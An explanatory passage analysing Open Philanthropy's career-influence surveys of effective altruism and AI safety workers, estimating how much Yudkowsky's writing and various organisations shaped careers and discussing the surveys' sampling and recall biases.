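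Open Philanthropy asked its advisers to suggest people with especially promising careers, preferably people who had come to their attention since 2017, so the sample was far from random. It invited 242 of these people, offered each $200 and got 217 replies. Most respondents needed two or three hours to finish the questionnaire.

Respondents first described their lives in their own words and chose the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Later they rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. Rose's team gave 1 point if something had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and subtracted the same amounts for harm.

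Yudkowsky's writings did well by several measures, as did those of Bostrom and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work on poverty and animals inspired much of effective altruism. Rose put all three in the top group, alongside 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and local and university groups. Rose chose not to publicly rank the members of this group, so the survey doesn't show whether Yudkowsky mattered more than Bostrom. But no item on the list got more than 10% of the points. Before the survey, Rose's team had thought that a few efforts might have had over 100 times the impact of the rest, and the differences turned out to be much smaller.

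All writings got between 20% and 30% of the credit, and organisations got 60% to 70%. When Rose looked instead at the four most important things people had named, and counted direct contact with particular individuals, the writings' share fell to about 15% and those individuals got about 30%. The percentages add up to roughly 100% because Rose divided the answers that way, so they don't show how many careers would have gone differently without any one author.

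The answers also depended on how the question was put. Open Philanthropy, which ran the survey and could see who gave each answer, came first or second when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Rose also looked closely at 50 of the responses and found that about a fifth were inconsistent. These people had named something from the list as one of the most important influences on their lives, then later passed over it in favour of something they hadn't named before. These inconsistencies fit Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people are often wrong about what influenced them.

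Rose acknowledges that the survey provides "primarily data about success stories". It missed people who had read the same books and lost interest, or who had disliked the community and left. This may matter for Yudkowsky in particular, because respondents tended to feel more negatively about organisations and writings associated with the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, than about others, even though they said some of these had done a lot of good. People who disliked them enough to leave would not have been in the sample.

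Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives figures for Yudkowsky. The 329 people in its table included staff at AI labs and at research and policy organisations, and some promising newcomers. Without prompting, each named up to four things that had mattered most to their careers.

| Influence named | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
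| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

Far more people named Yudkowsky's writing than any other author's. It came up three times as often as Bostrom's and more than twice as often as that of MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. But only 11% of people named him, and university groups came up more than twice as often. His total reach is probably higher, because some people will have read him without putting him in their top four, and others joined groups whose organisers had read him.

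The sample has problems too. Organisations that recruit people into the field supplied some of the names, which could raise their own figures. Respondents knew that the questions came from a funder of many of the groups on the list. The answers mainly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT made AI an everyday topic. The grantmaker who wrote the essay thinks that more people now come to AI safety without first joining effective altruism.

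Other estimates of Yudkowsky's influence are far higher. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post was the main reason most newcomers had joined the field between April 2022 and April 2023. The survey doesn't rule this out, because it may have reached few of those newcomers. But Wentworth based this on occasional conversations, and people who seek out a LessWrong writer are more likely than most to have read Yudkowsky. ChatGPT also came out during that period, so many newcomers would have had another reason to start worrying.

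Neither survey can settle whether Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", as Altman put it. Both included some people at AI labs, but Open Philanthropy chose its respondents because it thought their work might reduce the risk of catastrophe. To test Altman's claim, someone would have to ask the same question of the much larger number of engineers who build AGI but don't work on its dangers.
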